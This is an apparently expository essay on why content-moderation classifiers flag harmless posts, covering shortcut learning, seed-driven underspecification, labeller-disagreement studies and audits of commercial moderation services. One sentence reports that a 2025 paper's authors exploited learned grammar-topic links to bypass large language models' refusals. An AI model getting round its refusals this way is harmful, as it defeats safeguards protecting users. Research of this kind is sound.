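A slogan resembles the large input in this experiment because it is the same four words every time, while threats are worded in many ways, some of them ironic or in dialect. *Navigating Shortcuts* says one common explanation for why models rely on spurious features is that they are easier to learn. It adds that noise in the relevant features also makes models rely on spurious ones, and that models with very many parameters are more susceptible because they can memorise the exceptions.

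Puli and colleagues' proof covers linear models under particular conditions, although they report the same behaviour in neural networks. It also assumes a feature that determines the label perfectly, which moderation rarely has. Most wrongful flags can probably be explained more simply by the slogan carrying information that training used. But the experiment shows that a platform can't assume its classifier will drop a shortcut merely because the training data contain everything it needs to do without one.

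### Several rules with the same score

Sometimes several rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline (the model design, data and procedure together) underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data.

One of the paper's examples is a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the length of an infection in days. With invented values, a transmission rate of 0.3 a day and a ten-day infection give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do a transmission rate of 0.7 and a two-day infection. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, so those counts can't show which is right. But the ten-day version predicts that about 30% of the population will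 be ill at the peak, and the two-day version predicts less than 5%.

Nobody can write out the competing rules for a neural network in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues sample them:

1. They train the same model on the same data several times and change only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples.
2. They confirm that the resulting versions do about equally well on held-out data.
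3. They give every version a stress test, a set of inputs designed to expose one particular habit.

If the versions differ widely and systematically on the stress test, and held-out performance doesn't predict which versions will do well on it, the pipeline doesn't determine whether a model learns that habit.

Developers first pretrain a language model such as Google's BERT on a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a specific task. Researchers pretrained five copies of BERT with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions were right on between 96.0% and 96.5% of held-out cases. A stress test measured how closely each version's guesses about "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and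 was almost unrelated to accuracy. It varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. Some versions relied much less on gender stereotypes about professions and were just as accurate, so the task evidently didn't require them.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, ran the seed experiment on toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned one model 40 times and kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. On 34.2% of the comments in four test sets, at least two of the 35 versions gave opposite classifications. For another model, with 16 versions, the figure was 23.9%. The conflicts included comments on which human annotators had been unanimous, so they weren't confined to cases that people find hard.

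The 34.2% figure can only rise as researchers add more versions. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of comments, which is a better guide to how much depends on a single seed. The test sets were also difficult by design, and the published model was right on only 58% of the comments in one of them. Many scores may have been so close to the threshold that any small change would reverse the decision. The experiment shows that chance variation in training can decide whether a comment stays up, but showing that the versions had learned different features would take a stress test of the kind D'Amour and colleagues used.

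*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that predictions on individual items varied significantly with the seed, in this case on general language benchmarks. It cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed. Results from one seed can't show whether a model would behave the same way if it were retrained with another.

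### Three causes of the same wrongful flag

Suppose the dam classifier flags "The river is ours. Bring water and a hat." Before asking why the classifier learned to rely on the slogan, the engineers should confirm that it did. Finding that the slogan correlates with violations in the training data isn't enough, because a classifier may not rely on a pattern that predicts the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for reliance directly. Their system uses a language model to propose surface patterns that might predict the label, and keeps those that pass a statistical test. Another language model then edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the system checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. One pattern in a standard dataset multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten, yet neither of the classifiers they tested relied on it.

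If removing the slogan does lower the score, there are three likely explanations.

The classifier may have learned its reaction to the slogan from incorrect labels, perhaps because hurried labellers treated the slogan itself as a threat. To test this, policy staff can relabel the 1,000 slogan comments against the written rule, without seeing the old labels or the classifier's scores. If they find 50 violations instead of 700, the true rate is 5%, the same as for comments without the slogan, and the slogan's apparent link to violations came entirely from the labellers. Retraining on the corrected labels, with everything else unchanged, should then remove most of the reaction.

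**The labels were right, but the correlation holds only in the sample.** This happens if the engineers collected most of the slogan comments from violent channels. To test for it, they could bring the violation rate among slogan comments down to the 5% seen during the protest, either by adding 13,000 permitted comments that contain the slogan or by discarding all but 16 of the 700 violating ones. Adding comments is expensive, and discarding them wastes most of the evidence about real threats. This is one reason researchers have looked for cheaper repairs, such as giving some examples more weight. If the engineers add comments, they should also train a control version with 13,000 extra permitted comments that don't contain the slogan. If the wrongful flags disappear only in the version trained on the added slogan comments, the original sample was at fault.

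Experimental evidence supports the idea that variety in the data can expose a shortcut. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested a training method that compares several sets of data and suppresses relationships that don't hold in all of them. The method rejected planted shortcuts in text even when the sets differed only a little and the labels were increasingly noisy. It also helped with more realistic shortcuts, including actors' names, but it needed careful tuning for features that carry meaning of their own, as a political slogan surely would.

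**Several rules fitted the data equally well.** One version of the classifier might use the slogan to settle doubtful cases while another uses phrases that address the reader directly, and both might reach 96% accuracy on held-out data. To test for this, engineers can train the classifier 20 times with different seeds, check that held-out accuracy is similar across versions, and run every version on the same peaceful posts containing the slogan. If eleven versions flag most of the posts and nine flag hardly any, the training data did not determine which rule the classifier learned, and the platform deployed one of the eleven by chance.

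After relabelling, the engineers should retrain on the original data before they change the mix. Adding thousands of peaceful slogan comments would also break a tie between two rules that fit the original data equally well. An engineer who went straight to the new data might fix the fault but wrongly blame the original sample, when training had settled on one of the rules by chance.

The cause is harder to identify when all 20 versions flag the peaceful posts. D'Amour and colleagues would expect this from a structural failure, in which the slogan really did improve predictions on the sample. But one would also expect it from the artificial task of Puli and colleagues, where the model learned the shortcut even though it had a perfect alternative. Because different seeds don't always lead to different rules, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained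 several models at once with a penalty for relying on the same features. On questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave the same answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture.

The same technique could settle the harder case by forcing a version of the classifier to ignore the slogan. If that version does just as well on held-out data, then the intended rule fit the data, but ordinary training settled on a different one. If every version that ignores the slogan does worse, then the slogan helped predict the labels, and the engineers should re-examine the sample.

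### Do better pretrained models rely less on shortcuts?

Pretraining on text about rivers, dams and protests might reduce a modern language model's need for the slogan, but Teney and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information needed to perform the task as desired. Some of the missing information is specific to the task, and in their view it can't emerge simply from larger models and more data. A model couldn't learn from general text, for example, that this particular platform permits this slogan.

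Ravuru and Srivastava got mixed results when they compared BERT with RoBERTa, a later model of similar design with more thorough pretraining. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, where a known shortcut is to say yes whenever the two share many words. On a test set where that shortcut is right only half the time, BERT was right about 52% of the time and RoBERTa about 74%. The other task was to classify online comments as toxic or not. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments by label and by the identity group mentioned, then measured each model's accuracy on the combination where it did worst. By that measure RoBERTa did worse than BERT, with 56% accuracy against 59%.

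Better pretraining weakened a shortcut based on sentence structure but not one based on identity groups. A plausible reason is that general pretraining text contains many sentences that share words but disagree, while hostile language and the names of certain groups often do appear together. A contested political slogan looks more like the identity terms in this respect. However, both models are small by present standards, and the search method can find only patterns that a short program can detect, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style.

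Evidence about much larger models is limited. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models still rely on links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, and that its authors could use these links to bypass the models' refusals. They describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on the dataset containing the links. They didn't test reasoning models, and companies have since released several generations of stronger systems.

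A policy-following model can get from its written policy the task-specific information that Teney and colleagues say the training data lack. Evaluators still have to measure whether the model gives that information enough weight against what it learned in pretraining, and the seed test is of limited use for this. D'Amour and colleagues could pretrain BERT five times because it had only 340 million parameters. Repeating that with a current frontier model would be prohibitively expensive, and retraining only the last stage would miss the effects of the pretraining seed.

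## Studies of labellers: what the labels measure

Researchers have studied why labels depart from a written policy by having different people label the same posts, and by giving similar people different instructions for labelling them. The labels vary with both the labeller and the instructions.

### An opinion or a ruling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of labelling data. In descriptive labelling, labellers give their own opinion of a post, so the results work like a survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. A moderation classifier has to enforce one company's policy, so it needs prescriptive labels, as *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also argues. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset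 builders never chose between the two, so their labels were neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

To illustrate the contrast, they divided 60 labellers at random into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
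| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Going by the descriptive group's figures, two people labelling at random at the group's overall rates would have agreed about 67% of the time, so its 73.9% agreement is a poor result.

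The control group's result should worry platforms most. These labellers were given a definition and told to apply criteria, yet they agreed no better than the people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The control group had apparently relied on their own views. A company that gives its labellers a few paragraphs of public policy may therefore be collecting their opinions when it believes they are applying the policy. By contrast, Facebook's internal guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

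Detailed guidelines made the labels more consistent, but the experiment did not test whether they also made the labels correct. Twenty people following a guide that counted every slur as hate would agree almost perfectly, but they would all mislabel a post that quoted a slur to condemn it. Kappa would not detect this failure of construct validity because it measures only agreement.

### Beliefs, identity and party

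The label depends partly on who is labelling when the instructions leave room for opinion. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were, then asked about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing but no slurs, and five were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans.

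The more conservative the raters were, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.44, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Political leaning therefore accounts for only about 19% of the variation between raters (the correlation squared). Ratings correlated more strongly, at −0.57, with raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs. This is less surprising given that the scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, attitudes that some of the posts express.

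Some of the posts also resemble ordinary political argument. One asks why there is no white history month, and another complains about government benefits. A conservative who gives them a low rating may have missed the prejudice or may regard them as opinions about public policy, and the rating is the same in either case.

The political difference ran the opposite way on the other posts, with conservatives finding harmless swearing somewhat more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17). In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, a link that was barely detectable in the first study. They were especially likely to rate posts as racist if the posts contained a reclaimed slur. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how they rated the dialect, contrary to what Sap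 and colleagues had expected.

This reversal may explain a puzzling result from a much larger survey. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each, from a pool of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment. With other traits held constant, the odds that a conservative would call a random comment toxic were 1.02 times the odds for a liberal, a difference small enough to be chance. But if conservatives are more lenient than liberals about some comments and stricter about others, an average over random comments will hide both differences. The survey cannot show whether that happened or whether the two groups simply agree more than one might think.

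Other traits had clearer effects. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. If other participants flagged 30% of comments, the first figure would mean that LGBTQ+ participants flagged about 41%.

Kumar and colleagues also report that raters disagreed to some degree on 85% of the comments. This figure exaggerates how contested ordinary online comments are, because the researchers took more comments from the score ranges where people in a pilot study had disagreed most, and they counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement. Serious splits were much rarer. When the researchers measured the spread of each comment's ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.8, only 7.5% of comments reached 3.0, including an argument about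 slavery and free college.

A rater's identity doesn't always affect the labels much. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared a control pool of raters with pools of African American and LGBTQ raters. The control pool was slightly less likely than either of the others to mark comments as identity attacks or threats. On the main question of whether a comment was toxic, the control pool differed significantly from the LGBTQ pool but not from the African American pool.

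*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) compared how Democrats, Republicans and Independents labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news as positive or negative towards the LGBTQ+ community. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans, although all three groups had the same comments and guidelines. A platform that recruited mostly Democrats as labellers could therefore get a different dataset from one that recruited mostly Republicans, at least on this subject.

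Most of these studies asked labellers for their perceptions, so they show what enters a dataset when guidelines give little detail. They don't measure how much trained reviewers with a 300-page guide would still differ by party. Detailed definitions may not remove the problem entirely, since Sap and colleagues point out that other researchers had found bias against African American English even in datasets whose builders gave labellers such definitions.

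### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

Calling a comment toxic is different from wanting a platform to remove it. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 30% of participants would not have removed any comment, and about a tenth of them rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

A company might try to avoid this complication by asking labellers only for facts. If its rule forbids obscene language, it can ask labellers whether a comment contains obscene language, then use a computer to apply the rule to their answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking labellers directly whether the comment breaks the rule.

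The researchers invented four simple codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each. The forum code banned negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language. One group of participants, who did not see the code, said whether each of these features was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. A separate group read the code and judged whether the comment broke it. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

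Participants found fewer violations when they applied the rule directly, even though the two methods should agree because the code depends entirely on the features. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm somebody, whereas a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world. The experiment did not test this explanation.

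The effect on individual forum comments was weak. The two methods produced significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, and at the 5% significance level the researchers used, up to 5% of comments could appear to differ by chance alone. The evidence for comments therefore comes from the average over all 2,000 of them. When the researchers told the factual group that the purpose was to judge whether comments were respectful, the share that differed significantly rose to about 10%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

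The difference carried over into models. In all four settings, a model trained on the factual labels wrongly flagged more items than one trained on the verdicts. For forum comments, training a small language model on the verdicts instead of the factual labels raised accuracy by about 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model raised it by about 2.1%. This comparison is rough because results for forum comments varied a good deal between models.

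For the post that wished death on a dictator who "drank our river dry", a factual question might be whether it mentions killing somebody, and nearly everyone would say yes. Far fewer might say that it breaks a rule against credible threats. The experiment doesn't show how large that gap would be, because Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately avoided features that depend on a person's intent. Their result also applies less to Meta's reviewers, who already mark which policy a post breaks, than to general toxicity datasets. They cite Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, as an example of a system that relies on factual labels.

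By their standard, even the prescriptive group in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues answered a factual question, because the labellers decided whether a post was hate speech, not whether it broke a content policy. So a platform that wants labels to match its policy probably needs to give labellers a detailed guide and ask them whether each post breaks the policy.

### Intent and politics missing from the labels

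Some policies depend on a poster's intent, which labellers have no good way to judge. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, reviewed how platforms' policies treat intent and compared the policies with the datasets that researchers use to train abuse detectors. As of May 2024, Instagram allowed people to share hate speech in order to challenge it if they made their intent clear. Twitter's rules on violent groups covered those that "deliberately" target people. TikTok's rule depended less on intent than Wang and colleagues suggest, since it covered content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group, so an unintended attack could also break it.

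Intent received much less attention in the datasets. Of 42 papers that presented a dataset, 20 mentioned intent in the labelling instructions or definitions, and 15 gave labellers any context, such as the surrounding conversation or information about the user. Only three did both and also asked labellers to identify the target of the abuse. The count covers published research datasets, not what platforms give their own reviewers.

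Wang and colleagues warn that adding context can lower agreement because labellers may interpret it differently, although a lack of context can also cause disagreement. A company that judges its labelling by kappa may therefore have a reason to withhold context from labellers even when its policy makes that context relevant.

When only the labellers receive context, a classifier can also learn a shortcut, as in the earlier example of "See you at the site office on Friday". Wang and colleagues reviewed 168 papers on detection methods, of which 16 used information about the user and only two used the platform's policy or rules. Better labels would help most of these detectors only if they also received better inputs.

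A dataset's labels can omit political distinctions as well as intent. Hateful Memes, a widely used benchmark of about 10,000 pictures with text, labels each item only as hateful or not hateful. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 of these items to separate incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) from intolerance (content that threatens democracy and pluralism, for example by attacking groups).

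The old label mostly followed intolerance, matching it on 89% of memes. It also captured most kinds of intolerance well. For example, 92% of the memes newly labelled as racist already had the hateful label. But only 35% of the politically intolerant memes had it, a category that includes delegitimising opposing views and calling for the elimination of political actors. The hateful label was just as common in the whole sample, so knowing that a meme was politically intolerant gave no information about its old label (the correlation was zero to two decimal places).

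Only 63 memes were politically intolerant, and about 22 of them had the hateful label. With so few memes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 47%. Even the top of that range is far below the rates for other forms of intolerance. Small numbers alone don't explain the missing correlation, since only 58 memes showed intolerance of disabled people and 95% of those had the hateful label.

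The original labellers had not necessarily made a mistake. The benchmark defines hate as an attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability, and does not list political opinion. Herrmann and colleagues accept that focusing on identity may be defensible, but object that nobody had made this choice explicit. A platform that forbade calls to eliminate political opponents would be wrong to train or test its classifier on this benchmark, because the labels could be correct under the benchmark's definition and still not measure what the platform forbids.

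### What a majority vote removes

Dataset builders usually collect several labels for a post and combine them into one by averaging or voting. Voting corrects many of the mistakes that labellers make independently. Röttger and colleagues warn that voting can also hide informative disagreement and discard minority beliefs.

Suppose that one labeller in ten knows that a foreign protest slogan means "down with" the ruler, while the other nine read it literally as a threat. If five labellers vote on each post, the chance that at least three of them know the idiom is

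10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or less than 1%. A reading that a tenth of labellers share almost disappears from the dataset.

A classifier that can't tell the posts apart should score them at the proportion of their labels that are "violating", which is 0.90 if it trains on the individual votes and 0.991 if it trains on the majority verdicts. With a removal threshold of 0.99, the platform would delete the posts automatically only in the second case.

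A minority labeller may also just be wrong. Herrmann and colleagues settled their labels by majority vote among three annotators, two experts and a trained non-expert. The experts agreed with each other on 90% of the intolerance labels, while the third annotator agreed with each of them on less than 70%. Whenever the experts agreed, the third vote had no effect. The votes alone can't show whether the third annotator had misapplied the definition or had noticed something the experts missed, though many readers would consider it sensible to let the experts outvote someone with less expertise.

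Researchers differ over how to treat such splits. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive labelling as an error to remove, because it means either that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. This view is appealing for political speech because supporters of rival parties should face the same rule, whoever labelled the training data. People can also criticise a written rule more directly than an average of labellers' private opinions.

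Sap and colleagues, by contrast, treat disagreement between labellers as information. They consider majority votes inadequate for toxicity and recommend modelling how labels vary between people or between groups with different beliefs. A split vote on a political post may show that the public reads it in two ways. If the platform trains its classifier only on the majority label, it loses a warning that the post is contested and that a confident automatic decision may be inappropriate.

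The right way to resolve a disagreement depends on what the labellers disagree about. If one of them knows an idiom and four don't, the minority has read the post correctly. If all five understand the idiom but disagree about whether people should be free to wish a ruler dead, their opinions are irrelevant wherever the policy already covers the question. Where it doesn't, the disagreement has exposed a gap that only the policy staff can close. A vote treats these cases alike, so somebody has to read the disputed posts before anyone counts the votes. The first view is right that a classifier enforcing one policy needs one final label, but the majority's answer may not be the one the policy requires.

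Companies can also increase agreement by choosing labellers who think alike. Sap and colleagues note that the builders of some hate speech datasets selected crowd workers for their liberal ideology. This might be reasonable if such workers recognise the forbidden content more reliably, but the higher agreement would not be evidence that they do.

### From the labels to a classifier

Finding that labels differ from policy doesn't show that a particular classifier has learned the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues could link the labels to what a classifier learned because they trained models on labels whose origin they knew. *Hope vs. Hate* could also make this link, since its fine-tuned models reproduced the partisan pattern in the labels. Outsiders studying commercial systems have usually had only the systems' scores to compare with people's ratings.

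Sap and colleagues did this with Perspective on the 571 posts of their second study. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot. They infer that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of such posts much as people who score high on racist beliefs do. The correlations can't establish this, because they would be the same if every Perspective score were doubled. The analysis also compares toxicity scores with ratings of racism, which is not quite the same thing as toxicity.

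Kumar and colleagues collected their comments in 2019 and 2020, and their results describe Perspective as it was around then. Of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above, the typical rater found only about half even moderately toxic. The researchers then examined the 100 comments that Perspective most overrated and the 100 it most underrated, compared with their participants' ratings. Of the overrated comments, 82% contained profanity that people did not find toxic, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which Perspective scored at 0.83.

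Of the underrated comments, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, and 17% were political messages. One political message called the Republican Party a bunch of clowns. Participants gave it an average rating of 0.75, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, while Perspective gave it 0.48. Whether Perspective's score was an error depends on what a site wants to remove. A newspaper trying to keep its comment section polite might agree with the participants, but a platform whose policy protects harsh criticism of political parties would prefer the lower score. The participants reported what they found toxic and were not asked to apply either policy. The 17% covers only the most extreme disagreements, so it is not an estimate of how often Perspective missed political attacks.

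The profanity example looks more like a shortcut feature, since the classifier apparently reacted to a word that did no harm in context. But Sap and colleagues found that people with traditional values rated harmless swearing as more offensive than others did. If enough of Perspective's labellers shared that reaction, the friendly comment's high score could accurately reproduce their labels. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to see how those labellers marked friendly swearing.

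## Controlled tests of finished classifiers

Outsiders rarely see a company's labels, but they can often send text to its finished classifier and read the score. Researchers have used this access to test commercial systems with sentences they wrote or altered. These tests give the most direct evidence that a particular feature changes a score, although they don't show how the classifier came to depend on it.

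### Two kinds of test

The substitution test described earlier changes one element of a text. In an invented example, a researcher sends a classifier "Farmers marched to the dam this morning" and then "Anarchists marched to the dam this morning". If the scores are 0.08 and 0.41, the change of group raised the score by 0.33, because nothing else differs. A single pair might be a fluke of the wording, so researchers repeat the swap in many sentences and average the differences:

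effect of the swap = average of (score with group B − score with group A)

Nobody has to decide what the correct score is. The test only assumes that both sentences deserve the same verdict.

A functional test suite is a list of specific abilities, each with short test sentences and a correct verdict for every sentence. An invented suite for a rule against threats might include these:

| Ability | Test sentence | Correct verdict |
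|---|---|---|
| Recognise a plain threat | "We will kill the dam engineers." | Violating |
| Handle negation | "Nobody should kill the dam engineers." | Permitted |
| Handle condemnation | "He shouted 'kill the engineers', so I reported him." | Permitted |
| Tolerate a slogan | "The river is ours." | Permitted |

The tester reports the results for each ability separately. A classifier might judge 95% of plain threats correctly but only 20% of sentences that quote a threat to condemn it, and a single accuracy figure would hide the difference. Someone has to choose the correct verdicts, so the test suite assumes a particular policy. If a platform banned repeating a threat for any reason, a classifier that flagged those condemnations would be right, and the suite would wrongly count its verdicts as failures.

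### Early findings

Some of the first tests concerned words for identities. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues studied toxicity models that flagged harmless comments merely for mentioning a group. Their test set contains 77,000 sentences built from templates, half of them toxic, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this early work.

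Sap and colleagues studied dialect in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) and found that surface markers of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech than those of white-aligned English did. A dialect is harder to swap than a noun because a faithful rewrite changes many words at once. The correlation also can't separate dialect from other differences between the posts.

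Wiegand and colleagues (2019) examined datasets for topic bias and found, according to Hartmann and colleagues, that a single author had written 90% of the racist tweets in one hate speech dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset could do well, even on held-out tweets, by recognising that person's favourite subjects.

HateCheck, a functional test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, covers negation, reclaimed slurs, neutral mentions of groups, and counter-speech (speech that challenges hatred). Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, failed fewer of the tests than the research models did, but still had serious trouble with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. It sometimes flagged text about particular groups too readily, though not systematically. The suite does not cover dialect or implicit hatred, which demeans a group without slurs or other explicit language.

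Developers have therefore known about these faults for years, and researchers have published various repairs.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw between March and August 2024 to find out whether commercial services had fixed the faults. For the substitution test, they compared 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding majority, using 25,738 pairs made from Dixon's templates and 9,190 made from real posts.

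Most of the minority terms raised the score, often only slightly. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ+ people, whose terms raised scores on every service and in both sets of sentences. Among these terms, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with only 0.05 for the broader "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than the corresponding terms for white people. Amazon's service showed the largest increases, for Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's appeared the least biased overall.

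Adding a group's name generally raised the score more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A score cannot exceed 1, so the name can add little to the score of a sentence that is already full of abuse. The increase can also do the most damage in harmless sentences, because it may push a permitted post over the threshold. However, an increase of 0.24 may not be enough for removal if the post started with a low score.

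In a separate part of the audit, Hartmann and colleagues compared the services' classifications with the labels in four datasets, and Google's service did very badly for some groups. Given 200 toxic and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, it classified 385 of the 400 as toxic. Based on its error rates, the researchers expected a large increase when they swapped in Muslim terms, but they did not find one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors.

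Another possibility is that Google's service reacts to religious groups in general. "Christians", "Mormon" and "Hindu" were among the words that contributed most to its wrongful flags. If a classifier overreacts equally to both terms in a pair, swapping them doesn't change the result, and the classifier passes the test. Researchers can guard against this by including a version of the sentence that names no group.

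Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, which hides words in different combinations to estimate how much each word adds to the score, on sentences that the services had misjudged. Names of groups ranked high for every service. They then read a sample of 928 wrongful flags. In 27% of Microsoft's wrongful flags and 6% of Perspective's, the service seemed to have flagged a neutral sentence only because it named a group. Counter-speech made up between 6% and 9% of the wrongful flags at each service. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech.

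Some of the apparent errors may have been mistakes in the dataset's labels. The researchers who read the sample thought that 10% of OpenAI's supposedly wrongful flags, and 13% of Perspective's, were on sentences that really were hateful.

Perspective's results also show the effect of a threshold. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hatred, it missed 75% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet it gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Much of its apparent failure to recognise hatred therefore came from the choice of threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences, but would also have wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

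### The same tweet in two languages

A test can also change the language of a whole post. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations. They estimate that a platform moderating by these scores would act on about four times as many tweets in German as in English.

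Machine translation might have softened the tweets, so Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets on the same subject with the same software. In a sample of tweets, the median difference in score between the original and the translation was 0.085 for German and −0.006 for Italian. Softening could explain this gap only if it affected German far more than Italian, which seems unlikely.

Nogara and colleagues looked for German words that might explain the high scores and found none. They did find that a few exact scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than a tenth of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. That looks more like a technical fault in the model than the usual kind of shortcut, such as a learned association between German and rudeness, although only Jigsaw could confirm it. Whatever the cause, the swap shows that the language changed the score,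 which is enough to make a comparison between German and English speakers unfair.

### "Woke people" in seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, extended the substitution test to 125 groups, including many political ones such as "conservatives", "Marxists", "MAGAs" and "woke people". They built each hostile sentence from "all" or "some", a group, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society", and usually an ending such as "and they need to be wiped out". This gave 958,500 hostile sentences, or 7,668 for each group. As controls, they added 318,750 positive sentences, such as "All Lutherans are great people", and 60,000 neutral ones, such as "Some Lutherans are okay".

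They sent these roughly 1.3 million sentences to seven systems. Three were Perspective and the dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral. The other four were general language models that have since been superseded: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large.

For hostile sentences about "woke people", the mean score ranged from 0.417 at OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 at Mistral's. Fasching and Lelkes present this gap of 0.526 as evidence that the choice of system shapes what people may say. The figures for "Christians" help to put it in perspective:

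| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

The gap of 0.526 is the difference between two systems' scores, and most of it has little to do with woke people. Mistral's service scored hostile sentences about woke people at 0.943, the same as its mean across all 125 groups.

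The systems also score sentences on different scales. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the verdicts that OpenAI's service flags a sentence above roughly 0.40 and Mistral's above roughly 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. The four language models instead rated each sentence from 1 to 10.

Fasching and Lelkes also treat the wide spread of OpenAI's scores as a sign of inconsistency. This seems mistaken, because the sentences range from a complaint that a group is "too sensitive" to a demand for its extermination, and a good classifier's scores should vary too. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's service lay within a band only 0.014 wide, which is very consistent but means the service gave nearly the same score to many insults of very different severity.

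The last column of the table is more informative because it compares two groups within one system, using the same scale and sentences. OpenAI's service scored hostile sentences about Christians almost twice as high as the same sentences about woke people. This is strong evidence that the group's name affects the score.

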